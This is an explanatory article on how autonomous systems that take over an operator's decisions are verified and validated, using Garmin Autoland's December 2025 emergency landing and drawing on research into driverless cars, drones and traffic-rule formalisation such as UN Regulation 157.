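# Validating autonomous systems that take over a human operator's decisions

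## What the system takes over, and what validation means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do and when, without a person directing or approving each action. Examples include driverless cars and systems that fly aircraft, steer spacecraft, deliver medical treatment or carry out tasks on a computer. Each takes over decisions from an operator, the person who would otherwise act, such as a driver, pilot, flight controller or clinician. Validation means showing that the system and its requirements are right for the real task and setting. This is harder than validating ordinary software because it involves checking the system's choices, which are often made in circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

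A flight over Colorado on 20 December 2025 illustrates most of the problem. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland, an emergency system made by the avionics company Garmin, then took control and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account of the flight.

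### What Autoland does in a pilot's place

Loss of cabin pressure started the sequence. King Air Magazine (2023) describes the logic for this type of aircraft. Above 20,000 feet, if the cabin air becomes as thin as the air at 12,500 feet, the autopilot enters Emergency Descent Mode. It turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet. If the crew takes no action within a minute of levelling off, Autoland begins. Anyone on board can also start Autoland with a guarded red button, and it can start automatically if the pilot doesn't touch any of the Garmin controls for a long period.

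From there the system does the pilot's work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, lists the steps:

- It sets the emergency code on the aircraft's transponder and broadcasts a mayday call.
- It searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less, and ranks them by suitability.
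- It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close, and then turns towards the airport it has selected.
- It flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes along the centreline and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Autoland announces to controllers where it is going and when it will arrive, but it does not change its route on their instructions.

On 20 December a synthetic voice told the tower "pilot incapacitation" and gave a landing time and a runway. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, held other traffic and cleared it to land on any runway. Both pilots were conscious. Buffalo River Aviation, which ran the flight, told AIN that the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they could not use only part of the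 system. The company said they watched it throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

### What Garmin tested, and what the flight adds

Garmin began flight tests of its Autoland system in 2014 and made its first fully automated landing in early 2016, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. Aerospace America's *Garmin to receive Collier award on Nov. 4 for its Autoland innovation* reports that some of the company's test pilots used the system more than 300 times. The last round of tests before approval, in a Piper M600, covered coordination with air traffic control and staged events. It ended on 5 May 2020, according to Flying's *Piper and Garmin Certify Autoland on Halo M600SLS* (2020). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the system on that aircraft the same month. Garmin also had to analyse how the system could fail.

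All this evidence supported an argument with one large assumption, that nobody on board could fly. Automatic landing systems on airliners carry two or three of each critical component, and the safety target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that such a standard would have put the product out of reach of most small aircraft. Garmin argued that a system used only in emergencies could be held to a lower standard, and the American and European regulators generally agreed. Neither Straub nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

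The reasoning is sound for the case it describes. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. With an unconscious pilot and untrained passengers, the likely alternative is a crash, so the system saves nearly everyone it can. If two healthy pilots are in the seats instead, a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster may be far worse than the risk of letting them fly. How much worse depends on the ice, the mountains and the state of the crew. Tests that justify using Autoland when the pilot is incapacitated are therefore not enough to justify using it when the pilots are healthy. The King Air's flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation".

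Garmin described the December flight as the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency" (quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*). The flight showed that the whole chain could work outside a planned test, but it is weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed in half of all emergencies would still have an even chance of succeeding in a single attempt. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counts only one real-world activation.

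The flight revealed more about the assumption. Garmin had designed for passengers who might panic, and had spent less time on what a conscious pilot would want. One of the King Air's pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice explained that changing it would mean cancelling Autoland. The Air Current points out that the flight manual supplement does not mention that the system cannot break off a landing and try again. Straub said the company was learning from the event. The FAA opened an investigation.

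### Automation and autonomy

An automated system carries out a set procedure, while an autonomous system selects the action. The King Air used both in turn. Emergency Descent Mode is automation because the manufacturer fixed the turn and the target altitude years before the flight. Autoland, which then picked an airport and a runway that no person had specified, is autonomy.

An airliner's automatic landing system is also automation by this test, because the crew decides where to land and the equipment flies the approach. Regulators ask for evidence that matches that role. *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for statistical analysis in simulation, with flight tests in strong winds to check the simulator. The results show how well the aircraft lands and don't need to show that the crew was right to land there.

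A system does not have to learn to be autonomous in this sense. Garmin's engineers studied how pilots pick a diversion airport and wrote a fixed set of rules that weighs the same factors, including weather, runway length and flying time. The algorithm makes the choice in place of the pilot, and does so in three-tenths of a second, according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*.

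Autonomy is a matter of degree. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision and control, and then grade autonomy in seven levels, adapted from a scale for road vehicles. The upper levels differ mainly in what they leave to the operator. Under partial autonomy, the operator must watch and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to a request for help. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone in stated circumstances. A system's scope, meaning how many functions it covers, is separate from its level of autonomy. Autoland has a narrow scope, landing one aircraft on one runway, but a high level of autonomy within it. The King Air crew stayed alert and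 supervised it, so they used it at a lower level than its designers had planned for.

The part of a system that selects an action is the decision-maker, as distinct from the parts that sense and the parts that carry out. A machine decision has three stages:

- **Perceive:** the system takes in data about its surroundings and itself. Autoland registered low cabin pressure and no cancelling action from the crew.
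- **Reason:** it works out what the data mean and what could follow. Autoland's logic treated the lack of action as a sign that the pilots could not fly, and ranked the airports.
- **Select:** it settles on an action. Autoland took control and headed for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan.

Each stage can fail while the others work. On 20 December the data were correct and the destination was reasonable, but the conclusion about the pilots was false. Some older versions of the software do not read runway closure notices, so Autoland could rank its options correctly and still head for a closed runway.

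Designers limit such failures partly by stating where a system is meant to work. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and tasks, for which they built it. Autoland needs a satellite signal, a loaded terrain database and an airport with a published satellite approach. It also needs a working aeroplane. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* explains that after an engine failure the system could keep the aircraft from stalling on the way down, but would probably come down away from any airport. Under the flight manual, the pilot must also be incapacitated. The December flight met the technical conditions, but the pilot was not incapacitated.

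### Verification, validation and certification

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation, as defined above, also checks whether those requirements are right. A system can pass verification but fail validation, and Autoland's radio message is a small, clear example.

Once Autoland has selected a destination, it transmits a message that the Civil Aviation Authority publishes as a template, giving the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", its position and its expected landing time. An engineer can verify this requirement by activating the system and listening. On 20 December the system met the requirement, but the message was false because the crew was awake and watching. Whoever wrote the requirement had assumed that Autoland would be active only when the pilot was incapacitated, and the software has no other wording. Testing the system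 against its specification would not have revealed this error, because the specification itself contained it.

The error did little harm that day because the aircraft needed a clear runway either way, but it misled controllers about who was on board and what those people could do. Under the safety notice, controllers are to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active.

Certification is distinct from verification and validation, though the regulator may draw on both. Fisher and colleagues describe it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and they stress that this is a legal assessment and not a scientific one. The developer often brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because Autoland's certificate, for example, covers an emergency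 in which the pilots cannot fly, and is little evidence of how well the system serves pilots who can.

### Certified machines and licensed people

For most of the history of aviation, driving and medicine, a regulator certified the machine and a separate process licensed the person, who was responsible for judgement. American flight rules still work this way. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. Buffalo River cited this authority for its crew's decision.

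This arrangement let engineers leave a great deal unwritten. Fisher and colleagues observe that system requirements assume a trained operator will behave professionally but never spell out what that means. Licensing fills only part of the gap, because examiners also take much for granted. No one tests whether a pilot wants to avoid crashing or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. A pilot may also recognise a noise as bad without having heard it before. When software replaces the pilot, somebody has to write these things down and check them, and the existing checks may not work for software. For example, a written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and must reason about the subject, but a program could store every answer without being able to apply any of them.

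The same authors sort what a human operator contributes into three layers. Reactions are the moment-to-moment corrections that an autopilot makes. Rules are explicit requirements, such as the rules of the air. Principles, which pilots call airmanship, guide action when the rules do not fit the situation or should be set aside. Autoland handles reactions well. It can follow only some of the rules: it keeps out of prohibited areas, but it cannot detect other aircraft and so cannot give way to them. It applies almost none of the principles. If a vehicle is standing on the runway, Autoland will land anyway, whereas a competent pilot would climb away and make another approach.

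People remain accountable for decisions even when a system makes them. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that only a person or an organisation of people can be accountable. According to the article, if the King Air had crashed, investigators would almost certainly have faulted the pilots for leaving Autoland on, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. This risk to pilots is a reason to ask for evidence about the machine's choices before anyone has to rely on them.

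### What the evidence must answer

Evidence about a system's sensors has to cover whether the data leave out anything important, as well as how accurate the data are. Autoland, for example, has good data on terrain and, when the datalink works, on weather. But it has no data on people or equipment on the runway, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

**Does the system choose acceptably, and for sound reasons?** A good outcome is weak evidence of good reasoning. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds briefly to avoid a crash. The two look the same to an observer, but the first will repeat its mistake wherever its data are wrong. Autoland reached a suitable airport while acting on the false premise that its pilots were incapacitated, and the same premise could cause more harm on another flight.

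**Can it detect its limits?** This means detecting that it has left its operational design domain, or that part of it has failed, and responding safely. Autoland does some of this. It monitors its own components and switches to satellite altitude if the radar altimeter fails (Twin & Turbine, 2019). If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. It could not detect that a conscious crew put it outside its intended use.

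**Does it refrain from acting when it should?** On 14 September 2024, an unknown object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet about 1,540 feet above the ground on its approach to Austin, Texas. Autoland then activated without a command from the pilot, who was uninjured and flying the approach. It ran for about ten seconds before it was switched off, gave another warning a few seconds later, and took over again for nine seconds, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The pilot then landed normally. The report gives no cause for the activations. A ten-second warning and a disconnect button on the control stick kept the event minor, but both safeguards depend on a pilot who is able to use them. Too much restraint is also a failure, as with an automated air traffic controller imagined by Fisher and colleagues that prevents conflicts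 by grounding every aircraft.

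## Why validation gets harder when no operator decides

Ordinary software testing depends on three conditions that engineers rarely have to state: testers can list the inputs that matter, they know roughly how often each will occur, and a trained person handles the software's errors. These conditions weaken or disappear when a system takes over the operator's decisions. Engineers can work out much of this by analysis before testing.

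The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government on security and science, studied the problem for the Department of Defense. Its paper *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) concluded that established test methods would not be enough for the more complex systems. Most of the reasons it gives apply equally to civilian cars and aircraft.

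### Too many situations to test

An anti-lock braking system decides whether to pump the brakes by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. Engineers can test it with readings below, at and above the threshold, across the full range. If it behaves correctly throughout, they have little left to learn about the decision.

A driverless car's action depends on its current sensor data, what it has stored from the last few seconds, the purpose of the trip and the actions open to it. Each of these multiplies the number of cases to test. Suppose that 20 features of a situation matter, such as the speed of the nearest car and the wetness of the road, and that each can take ten values. A simulator running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try all 10²⁰ combinations, and adding one more such feature would raise that to about thirty million years.

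This count covers only single moments. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes a car that repeats its cycle of perceiving and deciding about every tenth of a second, so reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. What the car does in one cycle can depend on earlier ones, so the number of possible cases grows as the cycles add up. Engineers call this growth the state-space explosion, where a state is one complete combination of the system's condition and its surroundings.

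The number of possible situations would matter less if similar situations always produced similar results. Engineers can test a beam under a few weights and estimate how it will bend under the weights in between. But an autonomous system may respond very differently to a slight change in its inputs, for example if a small shift in viewing angle makes it classify a pedestrian as a signpost. Sparrow and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual statistical methods for choosing a few representative test points can guarantee adequate coverage. Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to validate, because engineers cannot easily predict which states they will reach.

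It is also unclear when to stop testing. For ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests have run. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios to measure against. Testers can divide speed, distance and weather into bands and try every combination, but the choice of bands is arbitrary. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even testing every combination leaves the probability of a crash unknown.

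### Nobody knows how often each situation occurs

Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand of them, provided that they choose the thousand fairly. Testers could treat driving situations in the same way if they knew how often each one arises. Zhao and colleagues show why this matters by defining the probability of failure per scenario:

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a fully specified scenario. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. Op(x) describes how often the scenario occurs in real operation, and the integral runs over every scenario in the operational design domain. The probability of failure is therefore the combined frequency of the scenarios in which the system fails.

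Suppose a car fails whenever the sun is low behind a red traffic light, and only then. Its probability of failure is the fraction of scenarios in which this happens, which could be one in 10,000 or one in a million. Tests can reveal the failure, but the same test results are consistent with either figure. To judge how much the failure matters, engineers also need to know how often these conditions occur on the road.

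The number of faults that testers find is a poor measure of risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these faults and barely change the risk.

Driving on public roads avoids part of the problem because the car meets situations as often as they really occur, so testers don't have to specify the frequencies. But rare crashes take millions or billions of miles to measure, and the result applies only to the conditions in which the car drove. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that driving data can cluster by route and weather and may contain correlated failures. Its statistical results hold only between significant software updates or changes in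 the operating environment, unless analysts extend the model to allow for the change.

The environment changes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report and research roadmap, gives examples such as people carrying umbrellas, whom training data may underrepresent, and new kinds of road furniture. The system can also change its own surroundings. If human drivers learn that a driverless car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often than they did during the tests. In defence, an enemy would look for situations that the testers had missed, but Sparrow and colleagues expect that even without an enemy, testers won't know how often situations really occur.

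### Competence that nobody wrote down

Licensing leaves much of a human operator's judgement unwritten, so when software takes over, each failure that the operator's training and common sense used to prevent needs its own requirement and test.

Sifakis and Harel mention a report of a car's autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Driving manuals don't cover this mistake because human drivers already know that traffic lights do not hang in the sky. An engineer might program the autopilot to treat a light as a signal only if it is near a junction on the map. That rule would exclude the moon, but also temporary lights at roadworks, so the engineer would need to add an exception and run more tests. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. Engineers can correct each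 such error once they know of it, but correcting more errors does not show that none remain.

A requirement can sound precise and still leave a lot to judgement. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of stopping at least ten feet from any pedestrian the system sees. A driver would know what to do about someone chatting at the kerb, or a police officer waving traffic through. *Grand Challenges* observes that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but that it is very difficult to turn "reasonable" into a set of requirements. An earlier workshop report, *Assured Autonomy* by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck.

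Accident statistics cover only the occasions when something went wrong, so they don't show how much human operators contribute to safety. According to the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), analyses implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and some people use that figure to argue for reducing the role of pilots. The NASA team interviewed pilots and tower controllers and searched flight data for occasions when people had kept things going right. In one flight, the crew slowed its descent early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. Safety reporting is not designed to capture such actions, and the interviewees regarded them as part of the job. The team concluded that any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft is incomplete unless it accounts for what people contribute.

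The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, has tried to quantify that contribution in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). Its estimate starts from the figure that pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights. Worldwide, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. That makes about 126,000 interventions per accident, or 157,000 per accident involving human error if such error contributes to 80 percent of accidents. The union has an interest in the result, and many of the malfunctions would have been harmless anyway, so these figures don't measure crashes avoided. They do suggest that a replacement system would have to take over a lot of work that doesn't appear in accident records.

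### Identical copies share their mistakes

Suppose a town puts up an unusual road sign, and each driver has a one percent chance of misreading it. If 1,000 drivers pass, about ten will probably get it wrong. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars pass, all running the same software, and there is a one percent chance that this software cannot read the sign. Then there is a 99 percent chance that every car reads it correctly and a one percent chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but the shared software creates a small chance of a disaster across the whole fleet.

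Sparrow and colleagues call these coherent failures. Machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment. Real cars would see the sign from different angles and in different light, so their failures would not match as perfectly as in the example. Human drivers also share some weaknesses, such as tiredness at night. But they vary in experience and attention, whereas a fleet may have only one version of the software.

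Because the cars in a fleet share software, a thousand of them passing the same sign on the same afternoon provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Shared software also means that one correction can repair every car, but a faulty update can spread just as widely.

Copies can also block each other even when none is faulty. Sifakis and Harel describe four vehicles that arrive at a four-way stop and strictly follow the right-of-way rule. Each waits for another, and none moves. Human drivers usually settle this with a wave or by edging forward. A test of one car would not reveal the problem, because each car obeys the rule.

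### Nobody is there to catch the error

A machine's safety record may look better because a person corrected some of its errors. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and an alert driver corrects nine out of ten. The car has an uncorrected error once in 100,000 hours. If the company removes the driver, the rate of uncorrected errors rises tenfold, although the software is the same.

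Engineers may have designed the machine to rely on its operator's help. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the radar in Tesla's driver-assistance system produced many false alarms about stationary objects while the car was moving. The system ignored these signals to avoid needless and possibly dangerous stops, and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. That trade-off makes sense only with an attentive driver. Without one, the developer has to reduce both false alarms and missed obstacles, which may require a different sensor.

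Keeping a person in the seat does not solve the problem if that person has too little time to react. At 60 miles per hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act will travel about 135 metres in that time. Sparrow and colleagues identify three difficulties for people who supervise a machine that normally works alone: losing track of what it is doing, noticing problems too late, and losing skills through lack of practice.

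Giving a human supervisor more information helps only up to a point. Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Barnes in which people guided a simulated convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a software planner. One version of the planner only recommended a new route, a second also gave the reason, such as dense fog, and a third added how old the information was. People and planner worked together most efficiently with the second version. The third overloaded participants, and they relied on the planner too much. A developer who counts on human supervision therefore needs evidence about the supervisor as well as the machine.

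### A wrong action does not reveal its cause

An investigator can ask a pilot who made a poor decision what they saw and thought, but a machine's action alone does not show whether it failed to perceive, reason or select correctly. For example, a driverless test car might not brake for a pedestrian crossing the road at night. Sparrow and colleagues worked through such a case while the investigation of a fatal collision involving an Uber test car was still open. The table lists the rival explanations and the records that could distinguish between them.

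| Possible cause | What the records would contain | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | No trace of the pedestrian in the raw sensor data | The sensor or its position |
| Perception | A trace in the raw data, but an object labelled as a plastic bag or placed off the road | The recognition software or its training data |
| Reasoning | A correctly identified and located pedestrian, with a prediction that the road would be clear in time | The prediction of movement |
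| Selection | A correct prediction of a collision, but a decision to continue or to leave braking to the safety driver | The rule for choosing an action |

All four would look the same to someone on the pavement, but they need quite different repairs. A team that guesses wrong could retrain the recognition software and leave the real fault in the braking rule.

The car has to store its raw sensor data, the objects it identified, their predicted paths, the actions it considered and the command it sent, so that investigators can tell the causes apart. Each entry needs a timestamp, because the car may have identified the pedestrian correctly but too late. Investigators also need an independent measurement of the pedestrian's position, since the car's log may contain the same error the car made.

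The records can be difficult to interpret. An autonomous system makes decisions using a world model, a store of data about its surroundings, which may be very different from a person's understanding of the same scene. The model can also be accurate but incomplete, so a car may brake badly on ice because its world model leaves out temperature. Sometimes the code is sound but the training data are not, as when software trained on cat pictures showing only house cats and tigers fails to recognise a cougar. In some systems the stages overlap too much for engineers to separate them cleanly.

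Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, raise the same problem in a different form. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simulated test system that records every plan, tool use, result and observation as a separate event, whether the plan comes from a fixed script or a language model. Such a log can show that an agent received correct information and then made a bad plan, but not what inside the language model produced that plan.

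### The case against black-box tests alone

A black-box test compares a system's inputs with its outputs and ignores what happens in between. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such tests cannot by themselves validate the decisions of a complex autonomous system. Testers cannot try every situation or draw a fair sample, so they need a reason beyond good results to expect that success in the tests will carry over to new situations. A sound decision and a mistaken one can look the same from outside, as with the two speeding cars that Fisher and colleagues compare.

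Recent work on autonomous drones supports part of this. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) examines safeguards that check a drone's decisions against limits. It concludes that comparing inputs with outputs is not enough to show that these safeguards are correct, partly because they must also fit the mission and people's expectations. It relies on large-scale simulation for the missing evidence.

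The IDA argument is too strong in one respect. If the software stays fixed and conditions are stable, engineers can use a very large amount of ordinary driving to estimate the overall failure rate without examining how the car makes decisions. But they cannot use that driving alone to identify the cause of a failure or predict the effect of an update. Examining the car's reasoning also has a limit, because engineers must know what good reasoning looks like. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that this would need new methods, and in 2024 Leahy and colleagues still described verifying decisions that use opaque AI as an unsolved problem.

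### What the 2024 and 2026 roadmaps propose

In their roadmap for an IEEE working group, Leahy and colleagues trace the difficulty to uncertainty, especially about events that designers did not foresee, and to context. Context includes the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision as well as the physical ones.

The roadmap recommends standard ways to write requirements for ethical, legal and social behaviour, and methods to connect requirements at different levels. A rule about pedestrians, for instance, has to hold from the sensor signal through the decision to the movement of the brakes. The roadmap also calls for systems that detect when their own models no longer match the world. In the longer term, a system might update its own verification by running new tests, though someone would then have to verify the part that makes those updates. The roadmap orders its goals but gives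 no dates.

Farrell and colleagues give a timeline in their report, which grew out of a five-day workshop in June 2024 where 30 participants discussed cases ranging from hospital triage to removing space debris. For the next ten years, they propose shared test cases, common terms, scoring methods and templates for evidence. In ten to twenty years, they hope to have standard languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees. They put self-verifying systems and broad acceptance by regulators more than twenty years away.

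These are the views of verification specialists, and nobody has measured how quickly the methods will arrive. Still, the report leaves open how many tests are enough, eight years after the IDA paper. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers for most of that time, so developers and regulators have had to decide without an agreed answer.

### Where ordinary methods are enough

Many functions that act without a person's command do not need any of this. Sparrow and colleagues call anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parallel parking simple autonomous capabilities, and expect them to pose no new problems for testing. Each uses a few inputs to control a few actions, so engineers can test the important combinations. Anti-lock brakes, however, are automation under the distinction drawn earlier.

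Controlled surroundings can also make a system manageable. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a robot in an assembly plant. The plant's owners restrict what the robot can encounter so tightly that engineers can predict its decisions. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes so far in closed factories and warehouses, where people have already removed most of the unexpected situations.

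Nobody tests human pilots in every situation. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, notes that examiners gain confidence in a pilot who behaves acceptably within set limits, and suggests that engineers might approach autonomous systems similarly. The comparison supports setting limits and testing within them. It is a weaker argument for testing less, because examiners can assume that a pilot has common sense, which engineers cannot assume of a machine. The roadmap also says that validation must continue as missions change, because earlier results may no longer describe how the spacecraft will behave.

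According to Sparrow and colleagues, ordinary methods stop working when engineers can no longer test the important combinations of inputs exhaustively. They don't give a number of inputs at which this happens, and a product can reach that point gradually. Engineers can still test cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead this way. If the manufacturer adds steering, more sensors and the ability to change lanes, the same product has to predict what several drivers will do and choose between responses. The original tests are then no longer enough, even if every new feature works well on its own.

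## What counts as a right choice

Suppose a broken-down van blocks a driverless car's lane. The car can wait, or it can drive around the van by crossing a solid white line, which the local traffic code forbids. A tester needs a standard to judge that choice, and the available standards were written with human operators in mind.

Regulators draw on three standards for a right choice. Written rules state what an operator must and must not do. The competent-operator standard compares the system's choice with what a skilled and careful person would have done. Absence of unreasonable risk concerns how much harm the system causes overall. Engineers have to interpret each standard before they can test a machine against it, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

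### Turning written rules into requirements

The rules operators already have to follow seem the easiest place to start, but they must be interpreted before software can use them. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout Britain's Highway Code would still leave an ambiguous specification. A driving test can rely on the code because the examiner interprets it while watching the candidate.

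One of the Rules of the Air says that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right if there is "danger of collision". An engineer could write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

□(headOn ∧ danger → ◇ turnRight)

The square means "at all times", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if this, then that", and the diamond means "now or at some later time". The formula sets no deadline, even though it looks faithful to the rule. An aircraft that turned right ten minutes after the encounter would satisfy it. Replacing the diamond with ◇[0,3] would require a turn within three seconds, but someone would have to justify that limit.

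"Danger" is harder to pin down. Here are two reasonable definitions, with figures chosen for illustration:

- **By distance:** there is danger when the aircraft are less than 2 kilometres apart.
- **By time:** there is danger when the aircraft would meet within 30 seconds if neither turned.

Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 50 metres per second each, 2.5 kilometres apart, will meet in 25 seconds. The time definition requires a turn now, while the distance definition lets both carry on for another five seconds. Two small drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each, 1 kilometre apart, will meet in 50 seconds, and only the distance definition requires a turn. Both definitions are fair readings of the same sentence, but software built to either would fail some tests written from the other.

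The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise them all. They describe one team that formalised three short passages, including the one on head-on encounters. The team then checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against those passages using model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of the model. Other requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill can do, and nobody can yet write those in a formal logic.

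Traffic law requires drivers to take "reasonable care" towards others, but does not define it precisely enough to test. Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed an interpretation called responsibility-sensitive safety, which has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. Mobileye also defined terms such as the minimum safe distance mathematically, so that testers have an exact pass mark.

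Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that these rules aim to keep the car from being at fault, when they should aim to avoid accidents altogether. A car that enters a junction on a green light is not to blame if another driver runs the red, but a careful driver who saw the other car coming too fast would have slowed down. The fifth rule partly answers this criticism by requiring the car to avoid the crash if it can, though how much that requires depends on how the engineers define "can".

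### When the rules conflict or run out

The blocked lane is a different kind of problem, because the rule about the white line is clear but following it leaves the car stuck. Fisher and colleagues use their three layers of reactions, rules and principles to separate such cases from ordinary driving. The reactions layer stops the car at a safe distance from the van. The rules layer keeps it behind the line, as on any normal trip. The principles layer applies only when the rules give no acceptable answer, and it determines whether the car may cross.

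Before anyone can build or test that top layer, Fisher and colleagues want to know in which situations the system should override a rule, how it can recognise them, and how it should then decide what to do. They suggest separating the rules the system must never break from those it may override, and ranking bad outcomes by severity. For example, a drone that is about to crash should hit a pile of rubbish on the kerb rather than the parked car beside it, and should accept almost any damage to property to avoid harming a person.

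Another of their examples is a failing drone with a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. If the drone doesn't cross, it will come down in a populated area, but there is empty land on the other side. A trained remote pilot would tell air traffic control and cross. A tester who checked only for boundary violations would mark that choice as a failure.

How engineers assess the software depends on how they built it. If it contains an explicit list of priorities, they can check the list directly. If the priorities are implicit in a trained network, they have to test the system in scenarios where rules conflict and observe what it does. This gives weaker evidence, because the system may choose differently in the next scenario.

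Separating the layers makes rule-breaking easier to inspect, but somebody still has to write the principles, and countries differ on which ones are acceptable. Fisher and colleagues note that under German law at the time, a driver could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life. A car whose principles allowed brief speeding to avoid a crash might satisfy a regulator elsewhere but break the law in Germany.

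### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators can avoid listing every exception by asking what a competent operator would have done. The best-developed version of this standard is in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The regulation forbids these systems from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it uses a simulated human driver to decide which collisions are preventable.

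The regulation offers two versions of this driver, one of which can only brake. This version notices a car in the next lane once that car's centre has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it starts to brake. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. A collision is preventable if this driver would have avoided it.

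Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and a car moving at a steady 40 cuts in ahead of it. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second.

- Before the model driver starts to brake, 1.15 seconds pass and the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres.
- While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 2.9 metres.
- At full braking, it shrinks by a last 0.7 metres before the speeds match.

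The total is 10 metres. If the gap was longer than that when the other car reached the 0.375-metre mark, the collision was preventable and the system has to avoid it. With a shorter gap, even this attentive driver would have hit the other car.

The regulation's main text also contains a formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the time to collision in seconds if neither car changes speed, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, which is later than in the driver model. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres.

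This comparison assumes that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide and the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The other car then takes about 0.78 seconds to move from the 0.375-metre mark to the point where the formula applies, while the gap shrinks by 4.3 metres. The formula therefore covers gaps longer than about 8.8 metres at the 0.375-metre mark, compared with 10 metres for the braking-only driver.

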